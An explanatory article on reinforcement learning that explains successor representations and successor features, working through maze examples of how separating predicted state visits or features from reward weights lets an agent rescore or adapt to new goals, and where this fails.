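# Successor representations and successor features: separating predictions about the world from reward

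## Background: agents, rewards and values

A successor representation is a stored prediction of how often an agent will visit each state if it keeps behaving in a given way, with earlier visits counting more than later ones. Successor features make the same kind of prediction about chosen properties of the states, such as whether they contain food or how steep the ground is. The agent stores rewards separately from these predictions, as a set of weights, and multiplies the predictions by the weights to score its behaviour. Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation in 1993. Engineers have since used it to build agents that switch between tasks, and neuroscientists have used it to model what parts of the brain do.

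Successor representations and successor features belong to reinforcement learning, which Murphy describes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) as a class of methods for sequential decision making. An agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent tries to choose actions that maximize its total reward.

### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the example of someone driving home from work. The driver is the agent. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's location, the time and the rain. An *action* is a choice available to the driver in that state, such as taking the highway or the back road. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. For example, taking the exit leads to a clear road on most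 evenings, but on some the driver ends up behind a slow truck. We write T(s′|s,a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s.

These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, and it requires the state to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. A decision problem with this property is called a Markov decision process.

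The agent receives a *reward*, a single number, when it arrives in a new state. For a driver in a hurry, the reward could be −1 for every minute on the road. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, write the reward as R(s′), where s′ is the state in which the agent arrives. This convention will matter when we need to count visits to states. A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the driver's policy could be to take the highway unless it rains.

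The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

V(s) = E[ R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

With γ = 0.9, a reward on the next step counts in full and a reward ten steps after that counts for about a third. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

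This framework assumes what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. They grant that the framework may not suit every problem. But it defines "a new goal" exactly, as a new reward function R with the same transition function T.

### The Bellman equation and temporal-difference learning

Values of neighbouring states constrain one another. The value of a state equals the reward the agent expects on its next step, plus the discounted value of wherever that step takes it. This is the Bellman equation:

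V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [ R(s′) + γV(s′) ]

The bracket contains the reward for arriving in the next state plus that state's discounted value. The two sums average the bracket over the actions the policy might pick and the states each action might lead to. For a given policy, only one set of values satisfies the equation in every state, so we can check a set of values by comparing each state with the states that can follow it, without summing rewards over an endless future.

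An agent that does not know T can still use this. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the first formal results on methods that correct each prediction by the one that follows it. His illustration is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method raises its prediction for days like Monday straight away. A conventional learner has to wait for Saturday. The update for values has the same form:

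V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R(s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old prediction and a new one based on slightly more information. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference each update corrects.

Sutton and Barto give numbers for the drive home, counting minutes as positive and leaving out discounting because the trip ends. Coming off the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10. The estimate at the exit should therefore have been 20, so it was 5 minutes too low. With a learning rate of one half, it rises to 17.5 while the car is still behind the truck. The trip from the exit actually takes 23 minutes. A method that waited for the outcome would raise the estimate by half of the 8-minute error, to 19, but only once the driver was home.

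Temporal-difference learning updates one estimate using another. With a fixed policy and a separate value stored for each state, it provably converges to the true values if the learning rate shrinks in the right way. Sutton and Barto report that in practice it has usually been faster than methods that wait for outcomes. Sutton presented it as a way to predict arbitrary events, not just rewards, and successor representations depend on this generality.

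### Storing values or storing a model

Sutton and Barto use a small maze to compare two answers to the question of what an agent should keep from its experience. A rat turns left or right at the start and again at a second junction, ending in one of four boxes. The two boxes reached by first turning left hold rewards of 0 (left) and 4 (right), and the two reached by first turning right hold 2 (left) and 3 (right).

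A *model-free* agent stores only values. After enough runs it has six numbers, one for each turn at each junction, including 4 for left and 3 for right at the start. At each junction it takes the turn with the larger number. It has no record of where a turn leads or what is in the boxes.

A *model-based* agent stores a *one-step model*, a learned copy of the dynamics, together with the reward in each box. To act, it runs the model forward, adds up the reward along each path and takes the path with the highest total. Both agents go left, then right, and collect 4.

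Now the reward of 4 drops to 1, and both agents learn this by being placed directly in the box, without walking there. The model-based agent changes one number, the reward for that box. The next time it plans, it finds that going right twice yields 3, so it goes right on its first attempt. The model-free agent stores values for turns, and it has not made a turn since the reward changed. Its stored value for going left is still 4, so it goes left.

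The model-free agent recovers slowly. Suppose the learning rate is one half, so each update moves the value of a turn halfway toward the best value at the next junction. On the first trip, the value of the final turn falls from 4 to 2.5. The value of the turn at the start doesn't change, because the best value at the second junction was still 4 when the agent passed it. On the second trip, the value at the start falls to 3.25, which is still higher than the 3 for turning right. On the third trip it falls to 2.5, so the agent turns right on the fourth. With twenty junctions in a row, the value at the start would not change before the twentieth trip.

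An agent that relies on stored values can have more trouble adapting to an increase in reward than to a decrease. If the empty box later held a reward of 10 and both agents learned of it in the same way, the planner would go there on its next run, but an agent that always follows its highest stored number would never go there.

Carvalho and colleagues explain the difference between models and values in terms of locality. A local change in the world, such as a blocked route or a changed reward, typically requires only a local change in a model. But a value sums rewards over a long stretch of the future, so the same change makes many stored values wrong, including those of states far from the change.

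The drawback is that a model-based agent has more computation to do when it has to decide. If each junction has two branches, two junctions make four paths and twenty make more than a million. Planners can avoid listing every path by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to all states, but each sweep takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which for 10,000 states and four actions is 400 million. Practical planners explore only some branches, which introduces error. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) model this error as growing with each further step of search in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. An agent with a perfect model can therefore make worse choices than one with a good table of values if the reward is far away and time is short.

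### Caching

Daw, Niv and Dayan call storing long-run values *caching*. They describe a cached value as a single number that summarizes the future but is not linked to the outcomes that produced it. The agent that stored 4 for turning left has no record of whether the 4 came from one large reward or several small ones, or from which box, so it cannot recompute the value when a reward changes.

Carvalho and colleagues use the word "cache" more broadly, for storing certain predictions about the future. With enough computation, an agent can use a model to make almost any such prediction, whereas a cached prediction is available immediately but doesn't help with others. An ordinary value is roughly a prediction of how much reward, as currently defined, the agent will collect from a given state if it keeps following the same policy. It depends on the reward, the policy and the dynamics, so a change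 in any of them can make the cached value out of date.

A model-free agent is rigid because the predictions it caches depend on reward. If it instead cached how often it will visit each state under its current policy, those predictions would stay correct when the reward changed. They would still depend on the policy and the environment's dynamics, which causes much of the difficulty with successor representations.

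### What "changing the goal" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different tasks, and a method can be exact at one of them and useless at another.

Scoring an old policy under a new reward means finding what the same behaviour is now worth. In the maze, the old policy of going left and then right was worth 4 before the reward dropped and is worth 1 after. An agent that knows where the policy leads needs only arithmetic to calculate the new value.

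To behave well under a new reward, the agent needs a policy that suits that reward, and correct scores for the old policy may not lead to one. In the original maze, suppose the box reached by going right and then left now holds 10 instead of 2. After a first move right, the old policy would turn right again and collect 3, so its scores from the start are 4 for going left and 3 for going right. Both are correct under the new reward. But an agent that picks the higher score goes left, collects 4 and misses the 10, because the scores assume that it will follow the old policy after its first move. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) note in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that taking the best-scoring action in every state yields a policy at least as good as the one it started from. The new policy may still be far from the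 best one. Sutton and Barto make the same distinction between prediction, which means estimating the value of a given policy, and control, which means finding a good one.

*Coping with a changed environment.* When a door closes or a shortcut opens, T changes but R, and therefore the goal, stays the same. The case belongs here because an agent facing a new task often faces both changes at once, and because experiments on animals test both. Russek and colleagues sort the classic maze experiments into those that change the reward and those that change the transitions, such as by blocking a passage the animal has learned to use. Kahn and Daw (2025) point out in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* that either change can invalidate a cached total.

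A one-step model does not by itself let an agent adapt to a changed environment, because the model still describes the old one. Sutton and Barto show this with Dyna-Q, an agent that learns a model and trains its values on experience simulated from it. In one maze, they block the agent's usual path after 1,000 steps and open a longer one elsewhere. The agent wanders behind the barrier for a while and then finds the new opening. In another maze, they leave the usual path open and add a shorter one after 3,000 steps. Dyna-Q never switches to it. Its model contains no shortcut, so further planning only makes the agent less likely to step that way and discover one. A variant that earns a bonus for trying actions it has not tried for a long time does find the shortcut. Dyna-Q fails here because it doesn't explore enough, and storing its old experience in a different form would not fix that.

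When the reward changes, a model-free agent has to relearn and a model-based agent has to plan again. Murphy's textbook covers successor representations in its chapter on model-based learning, under the fitting heading "Beyond one-step models". The hope is that an agent can cache predictions about the world, leave the reward out, and get most of a planner's flexibility with little more computation than looking up a value. The question is whether the agent can then take on a new goal without relearning what it already knows about its environment, and it has to be asked separately for scoring, finding and coping.

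## The successor representation: counting expected visits to states

Successor representations began as a way to generalize between states. A temporal-difference learner with a separate value for every state learns nothing about one state by visiting another. In a large environment, it has to share what it learns between similar states, and physical distance is a poor measure of similarity. Two squares on either side of a wall are adjacent on a map, but an agent may need twenty steps to walk between them, and their values can be very different. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed that two states are similar if the same states tend to follow them. An agent can learn this kind of similarity with the temporal-difference method it already uses to learn values.

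Dayan had tried the idea earlier, in *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, on a small grid with a barrier. One motive was *latent learning*, in which rats that wander through a maze without rewards learn almost as much about it as rats that find rewards there. An agent that stores only values can't do this, because without rewards it has no values to learn. Dayan gave the agent an extra unit for each square, which learned to predict how often the agent would be there in the future, with later visits counting less. From any square, the predictions were high for squares a few moves away and low for distant squares and those just across the barrier. The agent learned the way to the goal faster when it used these predictions as additional inputs for learning values, especially if it had first wandered for 6,000 steps without reward.

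In that simulation, the predictions only described the agent's position, and the agent still had to learn values from them. To use the predictions when the goal changes, we need the exact relation between expected visits and values.

### From visits to values

The successor representation, M, is a table with a row for each state the agent might start from and a column for each state it might visit. The entry M(s,s̃) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s̃ if the agent starts in s and follows a fixed policy:

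M(s,s̃) = E[ 1(s₁ = s̃) + γ1(s₂ = s̃) + γ²1(s₃ = s̃) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The factor γ discounts visits just as it discounts rewards. With γ = 0.9, we can also imagine that the agent has a 10% chance of stopping for good after each step. M(s,s̃) is then the average undiscounted number of visits to s̃ before the agent stops. In a task that never ends, each row of M adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, because the agent is in exactly one state at each step.

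To get values from M, we write the reward on the first step as a sum over all states, R(s₁) = Σ 1(s₁ = s̃)R(s̃). Only the state that the agent actually reaches contributes to the sum. If we do the same for every later step, put the results into the definition of value and collect the terms that belong to each state, we get

V(s) = Σ M(s,s̃) R(s̃), summing over all states s̃

or V = Mr, where r is the list of rewards. The formula is exact as long as the policy stays fixed and the reward depends only on the state in which the agent arrives. For a new reward function, the agent replaces r and multiplies again. In an environment with 10,000 states, scoring one state takes 10,000 multiplications, compared with about 400 million steps for a single sweep of the planner in the previous section.

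To choose between actions, an agent needs a separate row of counts for each action. M(s,a,s̃) is the expected discounted number of visits to s̃ if the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Q(s,a) is the sum of M(s,a,s̃)R(s̃) over all states s̃.

### Computing and learning the counts

If the agent knows the dynamics, it can compute M directly. Averaging the dynamics over the actions that the policy picks gives a matrix T, whose entry T(s,s′) is the probability that s′ comes next after s. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps ahead, multiplying again gives three, and M adds them all up:

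M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + … = T(I − γT)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, and the last step is the matrix version of the rule that 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x). Carvalho and colleagues describe M as a compilation of the transition matrix, in which long-run totals replace the individual transitions. (How much of the dynamics an agent can recover from these totals is a question for the later comparison with one-step models.)

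Dayan's version also counts the state the agent starts in. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, write it as (I − γT)⁻¹, which equals I + γM. Compared with M, each row has an extra 1 for the current state and discounts later visits by one more factor of γ. The numbers therefore differ between papers, but the agent chooses the same actions, because the extra 1 is the same for every action and the factor γ shrinks the rest of every score equally.

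An agent that doesn't know T can learn M from experience. After moving from s to s′, it updates the whole row for s:

M(s,s̃) ← M(s,s̃) + α [ 1(s′ = s̃) + γM(s′,s̃) − M(s,s̃) ], for every state s̃

This is the temporal-difference update for values, except that the reward is 1 for arriving in s̃ and 0 for arriving anywhere else. Each column of M is therefore a table of values for an imaginary task in which that column's state holds the only reward. A single move produces one error for each state, and none of these errors includes the actual reward.

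Storing M takes a lot of memory. Russek and colleagues point out that the number of entries in M is the square of the number of states. With 10,000 states, M has 100 million entries, or 400 million if the agent has four actions and keeps separate counts for each. A table of action values for the same environment has 40,000 entries.

### A maze in which the goal moves

Suppose a maze has three rooms. From the start, Left leads to a junction L, which has exits to rooms A and B. Right leads through a corridor to room C. Every move succeeds, entering a room ends the trip, and γ is 0.9. The rewards are 10 in A, 0 in B and 5 in C, and there are no rewards elsewhere. The agent has tried every exit and settled on going left and then to A. It reaches A on its second step, so this policy is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

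Suppose the counts start at zero and the learning rate is one half. The first trip to A raises the count of L after going left to 0.5, and the count of A after leaving L for A to 0.5. The count of A after going left from the start is still 0, because the agent had no counts for the junction when it passed through. On the second trip it rises to 0.225, and with more trips it approaches 0.9. Like values, the counts spread backwards along the path one step per trip. After enough experience the table looks like this, with the resulting scores on the right:

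| Action | Visits to L | Visits to corridor | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Score with A=10, B=0, C=5 | Score with A=0, B=10, C=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the start | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Right at the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| To A at the junction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| To B at the junction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Onward in the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

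Now the rewards in A and B trade places, and the agent learns this by appearing directly in each room. The visit counts don't change, so multiplying them by the new rewards gives the last column of the table. The old policy of going left and then to A now correctly scores 0, and the agent finds this out without taking a step in the maze or planning a route.

At the start, Left scores 0 and Right scores 4.5, so the agent goes right and ends up in C, even though the best route, left and then to B, is worth 9. At the junction it would choose B, which scores 10 there, over A, which scores 0. But the agent always turned to A while it was learning the counts, so its count of visits to B after going left from the start is 0. Multiplying that count by the reward in B gives 0, so the agent would go right however large the reward was.

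Stored counts lead to the best choice if the old policy's later choices are still the best ones under the new rewards. If the reward in A had dropped to 0 while B stayed at 0, going right would have been correct. The agent fails when the new goal requires a different turn further along the route. Even then it does better than before, getting 4.5 instead of 0, but the guarantee from the previous section covers only this improvement.

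### Traces of the old goal

M contains no rewards, but it depends on the policy, which was learned from earlier rewards. If the rewards change, M can be used to compute the old policy's new values exactly and immediately. Using M to find a new policy can fail, because M still counts the visits expected under the old one.

Dayan had already seen this on the grid with the barrier. After a short period of random movement, the predictions formed a smooth hump around the agent's position, cut off at the barrier. After 2,000 iterations with reward, the agent reached the goal almost perfectly, and the hump had become lopsided. In the long run, the prediction is γ to the power r for a square r steps along the agent's path and 0 for every square off the path. Dayan called this "a severe limitation", because the predictions lose the agent's early knowledge of the layout as the agent gets better at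 reaching the goal.

Russek and colleagues simulated a task with the same structure as the three-room maze. Their agent learned to reach one reward from two starting points, and then learned of a larger reward in a part of the maze that its policy avoided. From one starting point, it kept heading for the smaller reward. No setting of the learning rate or other parameters fixed this. Recomputing M from a one-step model before every decision didn't fix it either, because the agent still combined the model with its old policy. Later experiments used tasks of this kind to test whether people make the same mistake.

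The agent can recover by recomputing M for an improved policy. In the three-room maze, the new scores already favour B at the junction. If the agent recomputes M for a policy that turns to B, the count of B after going left becomes 0.9, Left scores 9, and the agent finds the best route. Piray and Daw (2021) point out in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* that improving the policy and recomputing M until nothing changes is policy iteration, a classic planning algorithm. Each round needs a new M and may correct only one more junction, working backwards from the reward, so a route with twenty junctions could take twenty rounds.

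An agent that learns only by walking has a harder time, because it now goes right and never sees what happens after going left. Suppose it tries Left once by chance and then turns to B. With a learning rate of one half, the counts after going left become 0.45 for A and 0.45 for B, so Left scores 4.5 and ties with Right. A second trip raises the count of B to 0.675 and the score of Left to 6.75, so the agent now prefers Left. Russek and colleagues avoid the need for new trips by letting the agent replay stored transitions between decisions. Each replay updates the counts toward the action that is best under the new rewards. With 10,000 replayed transitions, the agent solved the task that the other versions had failed. An agent can also keep the counts of several old policies and choose among them, which is the idea behind generalized policy improvement.

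In practice, the effect of the old policy depends on how far the goal moves. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) tested this in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid of 100 squares with separate counts for every state and action. When they moved the start and the goal by one square every 400 episodes, an agent that kept its counts and relearned only the rewards adapted much better than one that relearned everything. It also lost much less performance after each change than an agent that stored values.

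The goal then moved from corner to corner. An agent that took random actions 30% of the time learned to reach the first corner but hit the 200-step limit on the next one. When the goal returned to a position like the first, the agent solved the task easily. In another version, the agent went back to almost fully random behaviour each time the goal moved, then gradually explored less. It needed 34.5 steps per episode on average, compared with 99.5 for the agent that stored values.

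Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the representation is unsuitable for transfer between tasks with different best policies. That seems too strong given their first result, in which the old counts were a useful starting point. The failure in the corners also has two possible causes, because the agent needed new counts but first had to find the new reward. Random exploration helps with both.

### Learning the counts from random behaviour

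If the old goal distorts M, one remedy is to learn M from an agent that picks its actions at random. The counts then depend on the layout of the environment and not on any goal. In a grid example from Carvalho and colleagues, a square on the shortest path to the goal has a count of 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the best policy, because random movement mostly keeps the agent near its starting point. But squares off the path have a count of 0 under the best policy, so rewards placed there would not affect the score.

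Visit counts learned from random movement work well when there is a single reward to find. In one of the simulations by Russek and colleagues, the agent wandered through a maze at random while learning M, and then learned about a reward by being placed repeatedly in the square that held it. On its first trip afterwards, it took the shortest path. Under a random policy, the value of a square that doesn't border the reward is 0.9 times the average value of its neighbours, so at least one neighbour must have a higher value than the square. In a maze with reliable moves and one reward that ends the trip, an agent that keeps moving to the neighbour with the highest value therefore always reaches the reward, though not necessarily by the shortest path.

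The guarantee no longer holds when there are several rewards of different sizes. In the three-room maze, a random agent turns to A or B equally often, so the counts after going left are 0.45 for each. Going left scores 4.5 both before and after A and B swap rewards, and going right also scores 4.5. The agent no longer overlooks B, but it can't tell that going left is worth twice as much as going right. If room C held 6 instead of 5, the agent would go right under both sets of rewards. It would then fail even at the original task, which it solved using the counts from its trained policy.

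The same averaging affects any fixed policy. Piray and Daw note that random counts solve the simple task that Russek and colleagues designed to make a trained M fail, but that it is easy to construct similar tasks where the counts of any given policy fail, including those of a random one. Their example is one of their own tests, a tree with seven levels of two-way choices and a random cost at every state, where the agent must find the path down with the lowest total cost. An agent with random counts looks one step ahead and assumes it will choose at random after that.

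In some environments, this is good enough. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proved that choosing the action with the highest value under a random policy is optimal if three conditions hold. Moves must be reliable, different choices must never lead to the same state, and every ending must be worth either 0 or the same fixed amount. An action's value is then proportional to the chance of succeeding by acting randomly after it. Any action with a value above 0 can still lead to success, and since all successes are worth the same, any such action is optimal. The three-room maze breaks the last condition, so a certain reward of 5 can have the same value as an even chance of 10. The paper applied the result to language models that solve mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong.

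Random-policy values can also lead to good actions in some environments that don't meet these conditions. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) found that in many benchmark environments the best action under random-policy values is also the best action overall. In others, the agent first has to plan a few steps ahead and use the random-policy values only beyond that point. These studies concern values, but multiplying random-policy counts by the rewards gives the same values, so the findings also apply to M.

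Counting visits under a random policy also causes practical problems. An agent that explores at random collects little reward while it learns. It can collect more by choosing better actions and averaging each update over all the actions available in the next state, but it still has to try every action often enough to learn where it leads. Random counts also make distant rewards hard to detect. If a reward lies behind twenty two-way junctions, the expected number of visits to its state, counted from the first junction, is less than one in a million even for the correct turn. A small error in the estimated reward of a nearby state can then outweigh the distant reward.

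Piray and Daw propose a related table, the *default representation*, that avoids averaging over good and bad choices. They change the problem slightly by penalizing the agent for departing from a default policy, such as a random one. The value of a junction is then a "soft" maximum. To calculate it, the agent exponentiates the values of the options, averages the results under the default policy and takes the logarithm. For options worth 0 and 10, this gives about 9.3, whereas the ordinary average is 5. Without discounting, Left would score about 9.3 and Right 5 in the three-room maze, so the agent would almost always go left. The exponentiated values obey linear equations, so the agent can use one stored table for any rewards at the end points. In the seven-level tree, this method came close to the best possible result.

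The method handles chance outcomes poorly. Piray and Daw give an example in which every action in a state leads to +10 or −10 with equal probability. The method treats this state almost as if the agent could choose the +10, so it prefers the state to a better alternative. The table also gives up part of the separation between predictions and rewards. As *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, M does not include the reward function, whereas the default representation weights each route by the rewards along it. The agent can keep the same table when only the rewards at the end points change, and *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports efficient transfer in this case. But the agent has to update the table if the reward for passing through a corridor changes.

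## Successor features: which goals a set of features can express

A table of visit counts needs a column for every state, and many environments have too many states for an agent to list. If the state includes a robot's exact position, there are infinitely many. The chance of landing on any one of them is usually zero, so its expected count is zero. An agent that sees through a camera almost never receives the same image twice. Carvalho and colleagues add that an agent often doesn't know in advance which states exist.

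One solution is to count visits to regions instead of single states, which gives the *successor measure*. Another is to describe each state by a short list of numbers, its *features*, and to predict those. A delivery robot's features could be whether it has just dropped off a parcel, how much battery it used and whether it bumped into something. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) named these predictions *successor features* and showed how to use them when the reward changes.

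### From features to values

We write φ(s′) for the features of the state in which the agent arrives, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s′) = φ(s′)·w = φ₁(s′)w₁ + φ₂(s′)w₂ + … + φ_d(s′)w_d

The *reward weights* w say how much each feature is worth, so they express the goal. If we put this into the definition of an action's value, every term contains the same w, and we can take it outside the expectation:

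Q(s,a) = E[ φ(s₁)·w + γφ(s₂)·w + γ²φ(s₃)·w + … ] = E[ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + … ]·w = ψ(s,a)·w

Successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected discounted sum of future features if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For a new goal, the agent keeps ψ and multiplies it by new weights. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line is stable while prices fluctuate. The features are the quantities of each good, ψ predicts future output, and the weights are the prices.

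If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, ψ is the successor representation. With fewer features, ψ is a compressed version of it, ψ(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s̃)φ(s̃), summing over all states s̃. With 10,000 states, four actions and 20 features, a table of ψ has 800,000 entries, compared with 400 million for M. Barreto and colleagues note that if only a few transitions ever carry a reward, there is no need for more features than there are such transitions. In the three-room maze, rewards occur only in A, B and C, so three features are enough to express every goal.

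Successor features obey a Bellman equation in which each feature plays the part of a reward:

ψ(s,a) = E[ φ(s′) + γψ(s′,a′) ], where a′ is the policy's action in s′

An agent can therefore learn ψ with any method that learns values. It just runs the method on d imaginary rewards at once.

### Goals outside the span

The formula Q = ψ·w is exact only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The set of all such rewards is the *span* of the features.

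Suppose the agent describes the three-room maze with two features. The first is 1 on arrival in A or B, the second is 1 on arrival in C, and both are 0 everywhere else. The rewards are again 10 in A, 0 in B and 5 in C. The second feature's weight is 5. The first feature's weight is the predicted reward for both A and B. If the agent has sampled those two rooms equally often, the weight with the smallest squared error is also 5, so the agent expects a reward of 5 in every room.

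Its successor features are (0.9, 0) for going left at the start and (0, 0.9) for going right, so both actions score 4.5, although going left and then to A is worth 9. At the junction, A and B both score 5. Swapping the rewards in A and B leaves the best-fitting weights at 5 and 5, so the agent's scores don't change. With a full table of counts, the agent could score its old policy correctly under any rewards. With these features it can't, however much experience it gets, because they describe A and B identically. The span contains every goal that gives A and B the same reward, such as rewards of 3, 3 and 8. To express the others, the agent needs another feature, such as one that marks arrival in B.

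Barreto and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of features can express any reward, because one of the features can be the reward itself. But that feature may be useless when the reward changes. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the dependence on well-chosen features "the curse of φ". The paper also bounds how far an agent's performance can fall short of the best possible, and one term of the bound grows with the part of the reward that the features can't express.

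Features can identify every state and still be unable to express many goals. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) consider an agent whose features are its coordinates x and y, which specify its position exactly. A weighted sum of x and y is highest at the edge of the map, so it can't express the goal of reaching a spot in the middle. Touati et al. think this limitation is why features trained to encode the state failed to produce good policies in their maze experiments.

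They also give an example in which very few features are enough. Suppose the states form a ring of n positions and the agent can step either way. Two features, the cosine and sine of the agent's angle on the ring, are enough for reaching any position, although the obvious choice would be n markers, one for each position. If we fit these two features to a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the fitted reward peaks at the goal and falls smoothly with distance, so an agent that always steps toward higher fitted reward takes the shortest way round. On a square grid of 10,000 positions that wraps around at its edges, four such features are enough.

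The goal in this example lies outside the span, since a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine can't equal a single spike. The agent reaches it anyway, because the fitted reward has the same best policy as the real one. When a goal is inside the span, the agent is guaranteed to act optimally if it has the best policy for those weights. When a goal is outside the span, the outcome depends on whether the part of the reward that the features miss would have changed any decisions, as it would have in the three-room maze.

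### Learning the features, the predictions and the weights

An agent may have to learn the reward weights, the successor features and the features themselves. The weights are the easiest, because the agent sees the features and the reward after each step and can fit the weights by ordinary regression, without predicting the future. Successor features take longer, because temporal-difference learning has to carry information back from distant states. The agent also has to learn the features themselves unless a designer who knows which properties will matter provides them.

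*Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to learn all three from images. One neural network turned each image into features, and another predicted the successor features for every action. Kulkarni and colleagues wanted features that predict the reward and also distinguish states from one another, so they trained the first network both to predict the reward as φ·w and to reconstruct the image from φ. They trained the second network to reduce the error in the Bellman equation for ψ. Training alternated between the two networks so that errors in the long-run predictions did not alter the features.

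The agent learned to reach goals in a grid maze and in a four-room map of the video game *Doom* about as well as a standard agent that learned values directly. Kulkarni and colleagues then raised the reward at the maze's goal from 1 to 3. The agent quickly corrected its value for the best action at the starting position by updating only w. This tested only scoring, because the goal and the best route stayed the same and the agent didn't need a new policy.

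Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, apply this recipe to agents that have to limit some cost, such as time spent in a danger zone, while collecting reward. They keep the reward and reconstruction errors, scale every feature vector to the same length, and freeze the features after a set number of steps so that ψ no longer has to track changing features. The agent then uses one set of successor features with two sets of weights, one for reward and one for cost. When the costly areas in a grid maze moved, the agent adapted within a few interactions.

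Reconstruction is an indirect way to get useful features, because it weights every pixel equally. If the agent is a small dot seen from above, moving it changes few pixels, so a network can reconstruct the image well and still represent the agent's position badly. Kulkarni and colleagues identified learning features that discriminate between states as a major open issue.

### Features that collapse to a constant

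It may seem simpler to drop the reconstruction and train φ and ψ together on the Bellman equation for ψ. The error to minimize is then

‖ φ(s′) + γψ(s′,a′) − ψ(s,a) ‖²

*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent learning its features φ and successor features ψ together can reduce its prediction error to zero by making both constant. Suppose every feature is 1 in every state and every successor feature is 10. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Any other constants work too, if φ = (1 − γ)ψ. The agent predicts its features perfectly because they never change, but this solution is useless because all actions get the same score whatever the weights. In the paper's two-room maze experiment, the successor features of different states became almost identical during training. The problem does not arise when a designer supplies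 the features, as *Robust Successor Features* (2026) notes, because the network then can't reduce the error by changing what it has to predict.

Researchers have tried several remedies besides reconstruction. Some train the features in advance, before the agent starts on its tasks. Others add a penalty that forces the features to differ. Chua and colleagues instead replace the Bellman error for ψ with two errors that involve the actual reward. The first is the error in predicting the reward from φ·w, and it changes only the weights. The second is the ordinary error for values,

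R(s′) + γ max ψ(s′,a′)·w − ψ(s,a)·w, with the maximum taken over the next action a′

and it trains both φ and ψ. Constant features can't bring these errors to zero, because rewards differ between states. The restriction on the first error turned out to be essential. When most rewards are 0, a network can predict them well by shrinking all its features to 0, and without the restriction the agent learned much worse in a three-dimensional maze.

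Chua and colleagues had agents work through two tasks twice in grid mazes and three-dimensional rooms, with the reward or the layout changing in between. Their method matched or beat the alternatives, and agents with reconstruction or difference penalties often struggled. In one test, two rooms had slippery floors, which replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. At slip rates of 30% or more, the other methods for learning successor features failed on the second task, but Chua and colleagues' method still learned it.

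The method has a weakness when the agent must pursue very different goals, because the second error involves only the total ψ·w. With a single set of weights, mistakes in individual features can cancel out, but they may no longer do so when the weights change. However, Chua and colleagues trained a separate network to recover the true visit counts from ψ, and it did so accurately, so the successor features had captured much of the layout. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) builds on the method for environments whose dynamics change, where φ and ψ both have to adapt and can disrupt each other.

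Collapse can also be partial. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained features to predict the next state's features from the current ones and the action. This avoids choosing a policy or a reward, but all-zero features would again be a perfect solution. A common safeguard is to compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the network. With this safeguard the features didn't become constant, but those of different states grew more and more alike. Jajoo and colleagues point out that this shrinks the range of rewards the features can express. They added a penalty that keeps the features uncorrelated with each other and equally large on average, and even a small penalty stopped the states' features from growing alike.

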